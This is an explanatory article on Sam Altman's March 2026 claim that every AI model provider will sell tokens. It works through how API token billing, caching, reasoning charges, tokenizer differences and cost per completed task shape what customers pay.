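# Sam Altman's claim that every AI model provider will sell tokens

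## What Altman said in March 2026 and what the words mean

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on 11 March 2026 that OpenAI's business was going to look like selling tokens, and that he thought every other AI model provider's would too. A token is a unit of text, often a word or part of a word, that AI companies use to measure how much their models read and write. Altman said people would buy AI on a meter, as they buy electricity or water. Few of OpenAI's users paid that way at the time. Most people who use its chatbot, ChatGPT, pay nothing, and the ChatGPT Plus plan costs $20 a month whether the subscriber asks ten questions or a hundred.

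A model provider is a company that develops AI models and lets others use them, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do. Its technical work has two phases, which Altman explained later in the same conversation. In training, a huge number of GPUs (the chips that do most AI computation) process data for weeks or months and produce a file of numbers. In inference, someone puts a question to that file and gets a response. Altman compared training to the 22 years a person spends growing up and getting an education, and inference to the one second an adult needs for a physics problem. Compute is the industry's word for the processing capacity that both phases use. Inference produces the tokens a customer receives, so a provider needs compute for every answer it delivers, long after training has ended.

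Customers mainly use a model either through an app such as ChatGPT or through an API, an interface that lets their own products send requests to the model and use its replies. Providers usually bill API use by the token. This is metered pricing, in which the charge rises in proportion to use. A ChatGPT Plus subscriber instead pays a flat fee, which is the same each month regardless of use. Much of the disagreement over Altman's claim is about how far metered pricing will replace flat fees.

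### The question Altman was answering

The asset manager BlackRock, its infrastructure investment subsidiary Global Infrastructure Partners and the news organization Semafor hosted the event in Washington, D.C. According to BlackRock's *2026 Infrastructure Summit* (2026), policymakers, executives and labor leaders came to discuss a build-out that would take roughly $10 trillion of investment. An audience familiar with power plants and transmission lines probably needed no explanation of the comparison with the electricity business.

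The interviewer was Adebayo Ogunlesi, according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility*. OpenAI (2025) had announced his appointment to its board in January 2025, when he was chairman and chief executive of Global Infrastructure Partners and a director of BlackRock. On stage he used "we" for both OpenAI and BlackRock. The conversation was friendly, and after the remark about tokens Ogunlesi went straight on to Stargate, OpenAI's data center program, without asking what selling tokens would mean for ChatGPT subscribers.

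The remark came out of a discussion of OpenAI's fundraising. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had announced $110 billion of new investment, at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) lists the investors as Amazon, with $50 billion, and the chipmaker NVIDIA and the Japanese group SoftBank, with $30 billion each. Ogunlesi told the audience that this was four times the largest public share offering ever made, Saudi Aramco's at roughly $25 billion, and passed on a question someone had asked him about what OpenAI was spending the money on. Altman said it was going to infrastructure. OpenAI needs a great deal of it and has to commit to it years before the revenue arrives, and even so the company was always short of capacity. Ogunlesi then asked Altman to explain a phrase he had often heard him use, "compute is revenues".

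Before using the phrase, Altman had argued in a blog post that more compute would drive OpenAI's revenue as well as its research, as The Decoder reports in *Sam Altman says scaling up compute is the "literal key"*. Sarah Friar, the company's chief financial officer, published figures on compute and revenue two months before the summit. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) gives OpenAI's compute as 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025 (data center operators measure capacity by the electric power it draws). Annualized revenue over the same years rose from $2 billion to $6 billion to more than $20 billion, or about $10 billion per gigawatt in each year.

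Friar's figures are weaker evidence than they look, though. She described a loop in which compute brings in revenue and revenue pays for more compute, and three data points cannot separate the two effects. Her compute figures also don't distinguish training from inference, and only inference produces anything to sell. A more basic limit is that her revenue totals combine subscription and API income, so OpenAI's revenue could follow its compute exactly even if no customer paid by the token.

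### The answer, clause by clause

Altman's reply took about a minute and a half, and Rev's *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit* has it in full. He began by saying that OpenAI's business and "the business of every other model provider is going to look like selling tokens". This wording is looser than most retellings, since it is a forecast ("is going to") and a comparison ("look like"). Altman also put "I think" before the part about other providers. He named none of them and offered no evidence about how any of them earned its money.

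He then described how tokens can differ. They may come from bigger or smaller models, and a bigger model generally needs more computation per token. They may also involve more or less reasoning, meaning the intermediate text a model generates before its answer. Altman said both differences make tokens "more or less expensive", but he did not say for whom. A large model costs OpenAI more to run, but OpenAI may not pass that cost on to the customer. In either case, tokens as he described them are less uniform than kilowatt-hours.

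Altman then said that tokens "may be running all the time in the background trying to help you out", or may run only when the customer needs them. Tokens do not literally run, so he was evidently thinking of agents, AI systems that carry out many steps of a task without a person prompting each one. An agent that watches a mailbox all day keeps using tokens while its owner is asleep. People could choose the on-demand version, Altman said, "if you want to pay less". This is the first point in the answer where he was clearly talking about the customer's bill rather than OpenAI's costs.

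Finally, Altman said that at the upper end of the range, tokens might "work super hard" on a single problem that is valuable enough, at a cost of tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and someday billions. No flat monthly fee could cover a job like that, so if such customers appear, a provider will have to charge them for what they use or agree on a price for the job. The example is a good argument for metering very large users, but it has little bearing on someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe. Altman did not distinguish between the two kinds of user.

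Then he said, in the summary most outlets quoted, that OpenAI expects intelligence to become a utility like electricity or water, and that "people buy it from us on a meter". A few minutes earlier, he had said he hoped to make intelligence "too cheap to meter". He spent the rest of the answer arguing for more data centers, because he said a shortage would make AI expensive and leave it to the rich.

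### Three readings of "selling tokens"

The phrase can mean at least three different things, and evidence for one of them is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

One interpretation, which may be called the cost reading, is that every model provider produces tokens and has to pay to produce them. A student on the free version of ChatGPT, a Plus subscriber and a bank that uses the API all use the same kind of machinery, and OpenAI bears the cost of the tokens in each case. If Altman meant only this, he was close to describing how language models work, and the claim was already true in March 2026. Customers could also learn almost nothing from it about how they will pay.

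The billing reading is stronger. It means that providers charge customers by the token, so someone who uses twice as much of the same model pays about twice as much. The bank already buys this way, but the student and the Plus subscriber do not, and OpenAI would have to change the plans it offers them for the claim to cover them.

On the revenue reading, most of a provider's income would come from metered sales, whatever arrangement most of its customers are on. An invented example shows how much this can differ from the billing reading. Suppose a provider has 1,000 customers, of whom 950 pay nothing, 49 pay $20 a month and one company has an API bill of $3,000. The subscriptions bring in $980, so about three quarters of the income is metered, although only one customer is billed by usage. If that company's bill falls to $300, the metered share drops below a quarter, even though every customer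 is still on the same terms.

Each reading therefore needs different evidence. The cost reading needs engineering and operating costs, the billing reading needs price lists and plan terms, and the revenue reading needs company accounts. Altman's words give some support to all three. His remarks about model size and reasoning fit the cost reading, and Ogunlesi's question was about revenue, which fits the revenue reading. But Altman said that people would *buy* intelligence on a meter, which is hard to take as a remark about costs alone, so the billing reading is the most natural one, at least for the future he was describing.

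### What the press added

How far off that future was, he did not say. The answer contains no date, and "someday" applies only to the billion-dollar problems. Nor did he say that subscriptions would end. The word "subscription" does not occur anywhere in the conversation as Rev transcribed it. The recording starts partway through, but Lichtenberg (2026), in *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*, reported some of what is missing from the beginning, such as Altman's view that AI had become a "major economic utility" over the previous few months, and mentioned nothing about subscriptions coming to an end. (Token pricing came up again in October, when Cheeky Pint (2026), in *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*, published an interview with Altman that has a segment headed "Token pricing is fake".)

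Other outlets contrasted usage-based payment with subscriptions, though Altman himself did not. In the full headline of Telecom Live's *‘AI will be sold like electricity and water by OpenAI’* (2026), Altman explains "how you'll pay by usage, not subscription". dev.ua's *Sam Altman said that AI will be paid for “by the meter”* describes the model as "not a typical subscription", with payment depending on the computing resources used. Supercar Blondie's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI will be sold by companies* mentions the $20 Plus plan alongside the quotation and infers that Altman saw "a very different business model" ahead. Windows Central's *Sam Altman wants to turn AI into a utility* asks readers whether utility billing would be better than monthly plans, which assumes that one would replace the other.

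*Sam Altman Frames AI as a Utility* (gentic.news, 2026), which the site labels as AI-generated, makes the opposite mistake. It says Altman predicted that people will buy intelligence "on a monthly subscription", but he said "on a meter". People who saw only headlines about the remark could have concluded either that OpenAI was about to abolish subscriptions or that it was about to sell everything through them.

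Selling tokens need not end subscriptions, though the inference is understandable, since a given question is either covered by a flat fee or added to a metered bill. A company can keep some customers on a flat fee and others on a meter, or it can combine the two in one plan, with a monthly fee that includes a certain amount of use and a charge for anything beyond it. Altman had floated something close to that a year earlier. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman floats credit-based pricing model for ChatGPT* describes his March 2025 idea of turning the $20 subscription into credits. OpenAI would still have sold subscriptions, but subscribers would have spent credits on particular features, including Deep Research, and bought more when they ran out. Many ChatGPT users who replied on X disliked the idea and said they would hesitate to use the service for fear of running down their balance.

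### Altman's descriptions of a subscription business

At other times Altman has described OpenAI as a subscription company. At a 2025 event held by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, an interviewer asked him how the startup founders in the room could avoid being crushed by OpenAI. He replied that the company wanted to be people's "core AI subscription", according to the transcript in Sequoia Capital's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’* (2025). That subscription would cover ChatGPT, a few other important products and perhaps future devices, all using a steadily smarter model, and other companies would build on top of it.

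An audience member asked why OpenAI would keep the API in ten years' time if it wanted to be a consumer subscription and already got most of its revenue from consumer subscriptions. Altman said he hoped that "all of this merges into one thing", rather than defending the API as a separate line of business. People would sign in to other companies' services with their OpenAI account and bring their personal AI, with everything it knew about them. He admitted that the API at the time was very far from that. He did not say whether the person signing in or the company running the service would pay for the use, so it is unclear whether the merged product would charge by usage.

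The question also reversed the order in which OpenAI had gone into business. Altman told the same audience that its first product was the API, through which it released GPT-3 in about June 2020. Hardly anyone outside Silicon Valley noticed, he said, and the only real businesses he could remember people building on it were a few that sold automated copywriting. But OpenAI saw that people loved talking to the model in the Playground, a page for trying it out, even though it was terrible at conversation. That observation led to ChatGPT, which reached a much larger public, and by 2025 the company was describing itself by the chatbot's subscription. In March 2026 its language returned in some ways to its original business, selling access to a model for other people's software.

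In the spring of 2026 Altman described AI both as a metered input and as a subscription in one talk. Stanford's *CS 153* (2026) lists him as a speaker for a course on large computing systems that ran from the end of March to early June. *奥特曼：廉价Token重塑创业规则* (李), a Chinese account of a Stanford class that fits this description, has him telling students that a startup can now do, with an affordable spend on tokens, what used to take a very strong engineering team of a hundred. A business customer on a meter sees AI this way, as an input with a running cost. For individuals he imagined a service like an "OpenAI subscription" that connects all of a person's devices and keeps agents running in the background. In Washington he had listed such agents among the things that make tokens more or less expensive.

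According to 李, Altman also said that the early power companies advertised light at night rather than electricity, because most people did not know what electricity was or why they should want it. In his view, the AI industry had yet to find an equivalent that would make its value obvious to ordinary people. If he is right, what a provider offers the public need not be the unit in which it counts its output. A household could subscribe to a set of agents without ever learning how many tokens they use. The provider's pricing plan would determine whether the household's bill depended on that number.

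## How a request to a model becomes a bill

Companies that build software on a provider's API already buy AI by the token, as Altman described. Suppose an online shop's software sends each customer's email to a model to draft a reply. Each request contains 3,000 tokens: 2,000 for instructions and a returns policy that stay the same every time, and 1,000 for the new email and the customer's order history. The model generates 4,000 tokens of reasoning and then a 500-token reply. Depending on the model and its settings, the charge for that reply could be 19 cents, or it could be less than a tenth of a cent.

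### Splitting the text

Before a model can process the email, a program called a tokenizer splits it into pieces, called tokens, from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each one with a number. Developers build the vocabulary from the character sequences that appear most often in a large body of text. A common English word is usually one token, while a rare word, a surname or a serial number is split into several. An October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Pricing* put a token at roughly four characters, or three quarters of an English word. By that estimate, the shop's request is about 2,250 words and the reply about 375.

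The estimate is rough, but customers pay for the exact count. By November Anthropic had replaced the estimate with a warning that its newer models (Claude 4.7 and later) split the same text into about 30% more tokens than its older ones. At the same rate per token, the shop's email costs about 30% more to process after a switch to a newer model. The count also depends on the language and the type of content. Each AI company defines its own token and can change the definition with its next model.

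Much of the input a customer pays for is text that nobody wrote for that particular request. The model retains nothing between requests, so the software must resend the instructions and any earlier messages in the conversation each time. If the model can use tools, the request must describe those too. Anthropic's set of browser tools adds about 6,600 tokens to a request before the model opens a page. An average web page then adds about 2,500 tokens, and a research paper in PDF form adds about 125,000. At Anthropic's price of $8 per million input tokens for its large model, the paper costs a dollar to read.

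### Why output costs more than input

Providers charge more for a token the model writes than for one it reads, usually five times as much, because a model can process its input in parallel. All 3,000 tokens of the shop's request are available from the start, so the chips can load the model's parameters (the numbers that training produced) from memory and apply them to many tokens at once. The model writes its output one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. Writing 4,500 tokens takes roughly 4,500 passes through the model, although techniques for guessing several tokens ahead can reduce that number. Providers lower the cost by running many customers' requests side by side, so that they share each pass through the parameters. Even then, an output token generally takes more hardware time than an input token.

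This explains why output costs more than input, but not why the ratio is exactly five. OpenAI and Anthropic both charge five times as much for output as for input on their most expensive models and on models that cost one eightieth as much. The true cost ratio is unlikely to be the same for all of these models, so the figure is probably partly a convention.

A model produces reasoning tokens in the same way as the tokens of its answer, and providers charge the output rate for both. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists a single price for "response and reasoning". The shop's customer never sees the reasoning, and the shop may not see all of it, but reasoning makes up 4,000 of the 4,500 output tokens on the shop's bill. Google reports the number of reasoning tokens to its customers with each response.

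Customers have some control over that number. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists five settings for reasoning effort, from low to max. The setting makes the reasoning longer or shorter but doesn't fix its length, so two emails processed at the same setting can produce quite different charges. The shop learns the cost of a reply only after the model has written it.

### Input the model has already processed

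The 2,000 tokens of instructions and policy are identical in every request. Providers offer caching to avoid processing such repeated text from scratch. The first time the instructions arrive, the provider saves the intermediate results of processing them, then loads those results for later requests. The results for each token depend on everything before it, so caching works only for an unchanged stretch at the beginning of the request. A developer can therefore benefit from caching by putting the fixed instructions first and the new email last.

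Cached input is cheap but not free, since the saved results take up memory and the model still uses them for every token it writes. Anthropic charges 10% of the normal input rate for it on most models, 5% on Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and 2.5% on its large model, Claude Fable 5.2. Saving the results costs 1.25 times the normal input rate for tokens kept for five minutes and twice the normal rate for tokens kept for an hour. The customer saves money after one reuse in the first case and after two in the second. A shop that gets an email every minute will therefore save money, but at a shop that gets three a day, the saved results will expire before the next email arrives.

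The other two companies also charge for saving input, but on different terms. OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal rate to save input for 30 minutes, or 2.5 times to save it for 12 hours. Google has announced that it will charge 1.25 times the input rate for saving on several of its Gemini 4 models from 12 January 2027. It bills storage by the hour for one of its Flash models.

### The formula

In its help pages, OpenAI describes the calculation as applying a rate to each category of tokens and adding up the results. Written out, with any other charges at the end, it is:

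bill = (new input tokens × input rate) + (cached input tokens × cached rate) + ((reasoning tokens + answer tokens) × output rate) + tool and storage charges

Providers quote their rates per million tokens, so each token count times its rate has to be divided by a million. They charge a higher rate for new input that the customer asks them to save.

The response includes the token counts. In Anthropic's documentation, a sample record for a request with one web search lists 105 tokens of new input, 7,345 tokens of input saved to the cache, 7,123 tokens read from the cache and 6,039 tokens of output. At Claude Opus 5.5 rates, with the five-minute cache, that request costs about 16.9 cents. Output accounts for 12.1 cents, saving to the cache for 3.7 cents and the search for 1 cent. The new input and reading from the cache together cost less than a fifth of a cent.

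Altman's description fits the API best, but even there some charges, such as the search fee, are not based on tokens. OpenAI and Anthropic both charge $10 per 1,000 searches, and bill the text that the searches return as input. Google charges $14 per 1,000 queries after the first 5,000 in a month, but does not charge for the text. OpenAI also charges $0.10 per gigabyte per day for file storage, and $0.05 per active minute for conversations with its GPT-Live voice models. Anthropic adds $0.08 for every hour that an agent runs on its hosted service.

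Google charges only for requests that succeed, with one exception that took effect on 13 November 2026. If the connection times out after a Gemini 4 model has written more than 32,000 tokens, the customer pays for the tokens that can still be retrieved.

### List prices in early December 2026

The table below gives standard prices in dollars per million tokens, taken from the three companies' November 2026 price lists. It includes an increase that Google had scheduled for 1 December. The lists don't give model sizes, so "large", "middle" and "small" refer to a model's place in its company's range. For example, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes Astra as the most intelligent tier and Sol as close to it at a lower cost. The prices for Astra and Sol come from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, and the price for Luna comes from an earlier edition of that list.

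| Provider | Model | New input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra (large) | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol (middle) | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Luna (small) | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 (large) | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5.5 (middle) | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 5.5 (small) | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 |
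| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon (large) | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen (middle) | $1.50 | $0.075 | $7.50 |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (small) | $0.30 | $0.03 | $2.50 |

On the API, at least, customers pay more for a bigger model's tokens, which Altman had left open. An output token from OpenAI's large model costs 80 times as much as one from its small model. The ratio is the same at Anthropic, while at Google the large model's tokens cost eight times as much.

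At all three levels, OpenAI's prices for new input and for output are the same as Anthropic's. Two companies with different models are unlikely to have identical costs, so each presumably also considers what the other charges. In *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, the data scientist Max Woolf (2026) reads the two companies' price cuts over the summer and autumn as partly reactions to each other. List prices are therefore an uncertain guide to what a token costs to produce.

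Prices can also change quickly. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the model's price as $8 and $40, down from $10 and $50 for the previous version. Google gave customers half of their spending on Gemini 4 Carbon back as credits until 30 November, so the effective price doubled when that promotion ended.

Not every customer pays the listed rate. Anthropic negotiates discounts with some large customers case by case, and all three companies add 10% on many models for processing in a particular region. In September OpenAI also charged twice the usual input rate and one and a half times the usual output rate for long prompts to its GPT-6 models. Anthropic has dropped such surcharges on most of its models, but on Haiku 5.5 an input over 100,000 tokens makes every rate five times higher for the whole request. An input of exactly 100,000 new tokens costs one cent, and one more token raises the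 price to five cents.

### Paying less to wait and more to hurry

The price of the same model also depends on how soon the customer needs the answer. A million tokens of output from GPT-6.2 Astra cost $40 at the standard rate. Customers pay $20 if they submit the work as a batch, a set of requests that OpenAI can process at its convenience. Background requests cost $24 if OpenAI may take up to eight hours and $28 if it may take up to two. Fast mode costs $80 and Ultrafast costs $120. The Ultrafast price is due to double to $240 in March 2027, which would make it twelve times the batch price.

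Anthropic and Google have fewer price tiers, and both charge half the standard rate for batch requests. Anthropic's fast mode costs twice the standard rate and delivers output up to 2.5 times as fast. Google charges 1.8 times the standard rate for priority requests.

Providers don't explain these multiples in their price lists, but the general logic can be inferred. A provider needs enough chips for its busiest hour, which would leave some idle at other times. Work that can wait can run on those idle chips. It can also run in larger groups, so each pass through the model's parameters serves more requests. Speeding up one customer's output generally means running fewer requests alongside it, so that customer pays a larger share of the cost of the chips. The shop could use the batch rate for emails that arrive overnight if nobody expects an answer before morning.

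### The shop's bill

At the standard rates, the shop's request costs this much on OpenAI's large and small models:

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 new input tokens | $0.0080 | $0.00010 |
| 2,000 cached input tokens | $0.0008 | $0.00002 |
| 4,000 reasoning tokens | $0.1600 | $0.00200 |
| 500 answer tokens | $0.0200 | $0.00025 |
| Total for one request | $0.1888 | $0.00237 |
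| Total with 500 reasoning tokens | $0.0488 | $0.00062 |

On Astra the bill is about 19 cents, of which 16 cents pay for reasoning. The reply itself costs 2 cents. The input costs less than one cent, but would have cost 2.4 cents without caching. A developer can therefore save the most on a request like this by reducing the reasoning. Cutting it from 4,000 tokens to 500 lowers the bill by 74% on either model.

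Altman mentioned model size and reasoning together, but they affect the bill in different ways. A bigger model has a higher price per token. More reasoning makes an answer more expensive by using more tokens, without changing the price of each one. These effects multiply, so the large model with long reasoning costs about 300 times as much as the small model with short reasoning for a reply of the same length.

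The replies may not be equally good, and in practice two models would not use the same number of tokens for the same email. The $20 a ChatGPT Plus subscriber pays each month would cover 105 of these requests on Astra with long reasoning, or more than 8,000 on Luna.

### An agent that makes 200 calls

Suppose the shop replaces the drafting tool with an agent that calls the model 200 times to complete a difficult job, such as reconciling a month of refunds. If every call is like the one above, the job costs $37.76 on Astra and 47 cents on Luna. With the shorter reasoning, the costs fall to $9.76 and 12 cents. The batch discount would help little, because the agent usually needs the result of one call before it can make the next.

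Simple multiplication underestimates the input, because each call normally includes a record of the earlier ones so that the agent can keep track of what it has done. Suppose every call adds 1,000 tokens to this record, half of them the model's last answer and half new data. The first call still has 3,000 tokens of input, but the last has 202,000. The whole job uses 20.5 million input tokens, compared with 600,000 by simple multiplication.

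Without caching, the input for this job would cost $164 at $8 per million tokens, and the total would be $200. But nearly all of the input repeats the previous call, so it can be cached. At Astra's standard rates for cached and saved input, the total is $46.12, made up of $36 for output, $8.12 for cached input and $2 for newly saved input.

Woolf estimates that cached input makes up a much larger share, 96% to 99% of what coding agents spend on tokens. He concludes that the 75% cut Anthropic made in the cached rate between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 lowers the total cost by 70% to 75%. His percentages look more like shares of the tokens than shares of the money. In the example, cached input is 95% of all tokens but only 18% of the bill, because an output token costs 100 times as much as a cached one. Even with its reasoning cut to 500 tokens per call, the same agent would have saved only about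 46% by moving from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. Agents with much longer records and very short replies would come closer to Woolf's figure. He is right that the cached rate can be one of the most important prices for an agent, though it hardly matters for a single email.

Pricing conditions also matter more in long jobs. On Haiku 5.5, the agent's input would pass 100,000 tokens at the 99th call, and Anthropic would bill the remaining 102 calls at the higher rates. The job would cost $2.26 instead of 68 cents, which someone comparing only the small models' headline prices would not expect.

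Altman's example is a problem worth tens of millions of dollars, far more than any of these bills. GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of OpenAI's current large model, can write at most 128,000 tokens in one response. A response of that length costs $6.40 at the model's standard rate of $50 per million output tokens. Spending $10 million on output at that rate would take more than 1.5 million such responses.

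## Why the same number of tokens can buy different amounts of work

One provider's token is not the same quantity as another's, and neither is a fixed amount of work, so the online shop can't choose a model from the price list alone. A kilowatt-hour, by contrast, is 3.6 million joules whichever company supplies it, so a household can tell which of two electricity contracts is cheaper from the price per kilowatt-hour.

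Producing a token is a physical computation that consumes electricity, and a larger model needs more computation for each token. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) takes the comparison with electricity literally because of this physical basis, and gives the token the role that the kilowatt-hour has in energy accounting. A company can count tokens and budget for them, but tokens from models of different sizes aren't equal.

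### Different counts for the same text

Companies use different tokenizers, so one can charge for more tokens than another for the same document. In *How Long Is a Piece of String?*, Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026) ran ten tokenizers on 50 samples each of eight kinds of text. For most kinds, including essays, code and web pages, the most efficient tokenizer fitted roughly 20% to 50% more characters into a token than the least efficient one. For long strings of digits and for emoji, it fitted about twice as many.

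They also tested the rule that a token is about three quarters of a word. Claude's and Gemini's tokens covered well over three quarters of a word on the 5,000 most common English words. DeepSeek's and Mistral's averaged closer to 0.6 of a word on the 10,000 most common. The measurements stop at Claude 4.5. Anthropic has since changed its tokenizer, so Claude has probably lost much of its advantage.

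The differences between languages are larger. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) compares matching sentences in English, Hindi and Marathi. The Hindi sentences took 4.78 times as many tokens as the English ones with OpenAI's GPT-4 tokenizer, 1.57 times as many with its GPT-4o tokenizer, and 1.31 times as many with a tokenizer from Sarvam, which builds models for Indian languages. At the same price per token, a Hindi speaker pays more than an English speaker for the same content by these same ratios. Because the sentences didn't change, the improvement came entirely from the tokenizers' vocabularies. The comparison leaves out Claude and Gemini, whose tokenizers are not public.

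### Different numbers of tokens for the same task

Models differ much more in how many tokens they use to reach an answer. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared what eight reasoning models cost to run on nine sets of tasks, including competition mathematics, science questions and programming. In 55 of the 252 comparisons between two models on the same set of tasks (21.8%), the model with the lower list price cost more to use.

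Google's list price for Gemini 3 Flash was 78% below OpenAI's for GPT-5.2, but running the full set of tasks cost $643 on Gemini and $527 on GPT-5.2. On one problem, about the odds of winning a lottery, both models found the right answer by a similar method. GPT-5.2 used 461 reasoning tokens and Gemini used 11,749, which made Gemini's answer two and a half times as expensive. When the researchers recalculated the bills as if reasoning were free, the average number of reversals per set of tasks fell from 6.1 to 1.8.

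*The Price of Thinking* (2026) cites research that found a higher rate of reversals, about one in three of 336 comparisons. It also notes that this research ran each model at only one reasoning setting. A customer who chose a lower setting might get a different ranking.

List prices are probably a reliable guide to cost for jobs that are mostly reading, but less so for jobs that are mostly reasoning. *Switchcraft* (2026) measured what models cost on 9,732 requests that involved calling software tools. The order by actual cost matched the order by list price, except that the two cheapest models swapped places. For most of the models, input made up 58% to 86% of the cost. The models received much the same input, so differences in the length of their output had less effect on the total.

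The same model can also use very different numbers of tokens on the same job from one run to the next. In *How Do Coding Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models as agents on 500 programming problems. The most expensive run on a problem typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases the token counts differed by a factor of 30. Accuracy was highest at intermediate costs and fell as runs became more expensive. When asked to predict their own token use before starting, the models usually guessed too low, and their predictions correlated only weakly or moderately with actual use (0.39 at best), so a customer can't get a reliable estimate in advance even from the model that will do the job.

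Results in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) seem to show the opposite. On one of its five programming tasks, an agent working from the original bug report succeeded 47% of the time at low reasoning effort and 99% at high effort. The findings are compatible because more effort can help with a job that needs it, while at any given setting the longest runs are often those in which the agent has stopped making progress. The customer's instructions also matter. When the researchers rewrote the same bug report as a structured specification, the success rate across ten versions was 99.6%, so clear instructions raised the success rate about as much as the extra reasoning did.

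### Cost per completed task

What the shop wants to buy is a correct reply or a reconciled account, so it needs to know the cost of work that succeeds. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) gives a simple measure:

cost per completed task = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

A model that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average, so a finished task costs twice as much as an attempt. If the model never succeeds, the cost is infinite, however cheap its tokens are.

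Suppose one model charges $10 per million output tokens and uses 20,000 of them on a task, while another charges $2 and uses 150,000. Ignoring input, an attempt costs $0.20 on the first model and $0.30 on the second, although the second model's tokens are 80% cheaper. If the first model succeeds 80% of the time and the second 60%, a completed task costs $0.25 on the first and $0.50 on the second. If the success rates are instead 50% and 90%, a completed task costs $0.40 on the first and about $0.33 on the second. The second model costs less per completed task whenever its success rate is more than 1.5 times that of the first.

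The formula leaves out the cost of checking whether an attempt worked. If someone at the shop spends a dollar's worth of time checking each result, the costs in that last case become $2.40 and $1.44. The 10-cent difference in token charges per attempt then hardly matters. A buyer whose staff check everything should therefore care more about the success rate than about token prices.

The formula also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. PitchBook's *Anthropic is winning on value not price* (2026) objects that a model that misreads a task once tends to misread it again. If a model succeeds on 60 of 100 tasks and its failures are random, retries will eventually finish all 100. But if it always fails on the same 40, the shop pays for the retries and still needs a better model or a person to do those tasks. In that case, the formula makes cheap, unreliable models look better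 than they are.

Some mistakes also go unnoticed until they have done damage, which is another reason to pay more for a better model's tokens. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) assigns a dollar cost to errors and compares reasoning models with cheaper non-reasoning ones on difficult math questions. The reasoning models were the better choice once a wrong answer cost the user more than $0.20. Including the cost of waiting time, at up to $5 a minute, raised that threshold to about $10. Both figures come from models that have since been replaced, but the method still applies. A shop could easily lose more than $10 on a wrong refund but might lose nothing from a clumsy sentence in a reply.

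### What current models cost per task

*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, reports the cost per task for three leading models working as coding agents. The last column of the table divides each cost by the model's score to roughly estimate the cost per success.

| Model and setting | Score | Average cost per task | Cost ÷ score |
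|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon (xhigh) | 59 | $6.86 | about $11.60 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 58 | $12.61 | about $21.70 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (xhigh) | 58 | $15.47 | about $26.70 |

Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes how the company gets these numbers. The agents attempt 322 tasks, three times each. The tasks include changing real open-source software, working at a computer's command line, and answering questions about a body of code. The company applies API list prices to the token counts that providers report, and adjusts for how much of a model's input is typically cached. Its averages include failed attempts, so "cost per task" here means cost per attempt. The score is only approximately a success rate, because a successful change to open-source software earns between 70% and 100% of the marks. The three scores are so close, however, that no reasonable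 correction would change the ranking.

The results also show that token prices alone don't determine how much a task costs. Anthropic charges twice as much for Fable 5.2's new input and output as for Opus 5.5's, but the average task cost only 23% more on Fable. Part of the reason must be that cached input, which agents use in large amounts, costs the same on both models. On a broader set of tasks, Artificial Analysis found that Neon used about 15% more output tokens than its predecessor, Gemini 4 Carbon, but cost about 17% less per task because Google had set its token prices 25% lower.

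Each of these costs is for a model running in particular software at a particular effort setting. Neon ran in Google's Antigravity and the Claude models ran in Anthropic's Claude Code, so some of the difference may come from the software. The scores also depend on the choice of tests. In October, Carbon scored 59 as a coding agent in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). In November it scored 55, after Artificial Analysis had replaced one of the three tests and revised another. The costs also don't apply to everyone who uses these agents, because many people pay for them through subscriptions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks*.

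The range across the whole market is much wider. Costs ran from about 3 cents to $3 per task on a chart of general tasks that the programmer Simon Willison discussed in summer 2026. The cheapest model highlighted on it, DeepSeek V4 Flash, cost about a tenth as much as several models that scored no better.

### Altman's thousandfold reduction

At the BlackRock summit, Altman also talked about the cost of an answer rather than the cost of a token. According to Rev's transcript, he said that the same answer to a hard problem cost about 1,000 times less with GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's latest model, than with o1, its first reasoning model. He said o1 had come out 16 months earlier, or maybe a little longer. He was discussing electricity and hoping for "a miracle" in efficiency that would give the industry time to build power plants, and he offered the figure as evidence that large gains were possible.

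He didn't name the problem or the test behind the thousandfold figure. Nor did he say whether he meant OpenAI's cost of producing the answer or the customer's cost of buying it. The price of a token has fallen far less than that. According to Chen and colleagues, OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4 in 2023 and $14 for GPT-5.2, a roughly fourfold drop over a longer period. If the thousandfold figure refers to customers' costs, most of the reduction must have come from using fewer tokens or needing fewer attempts.

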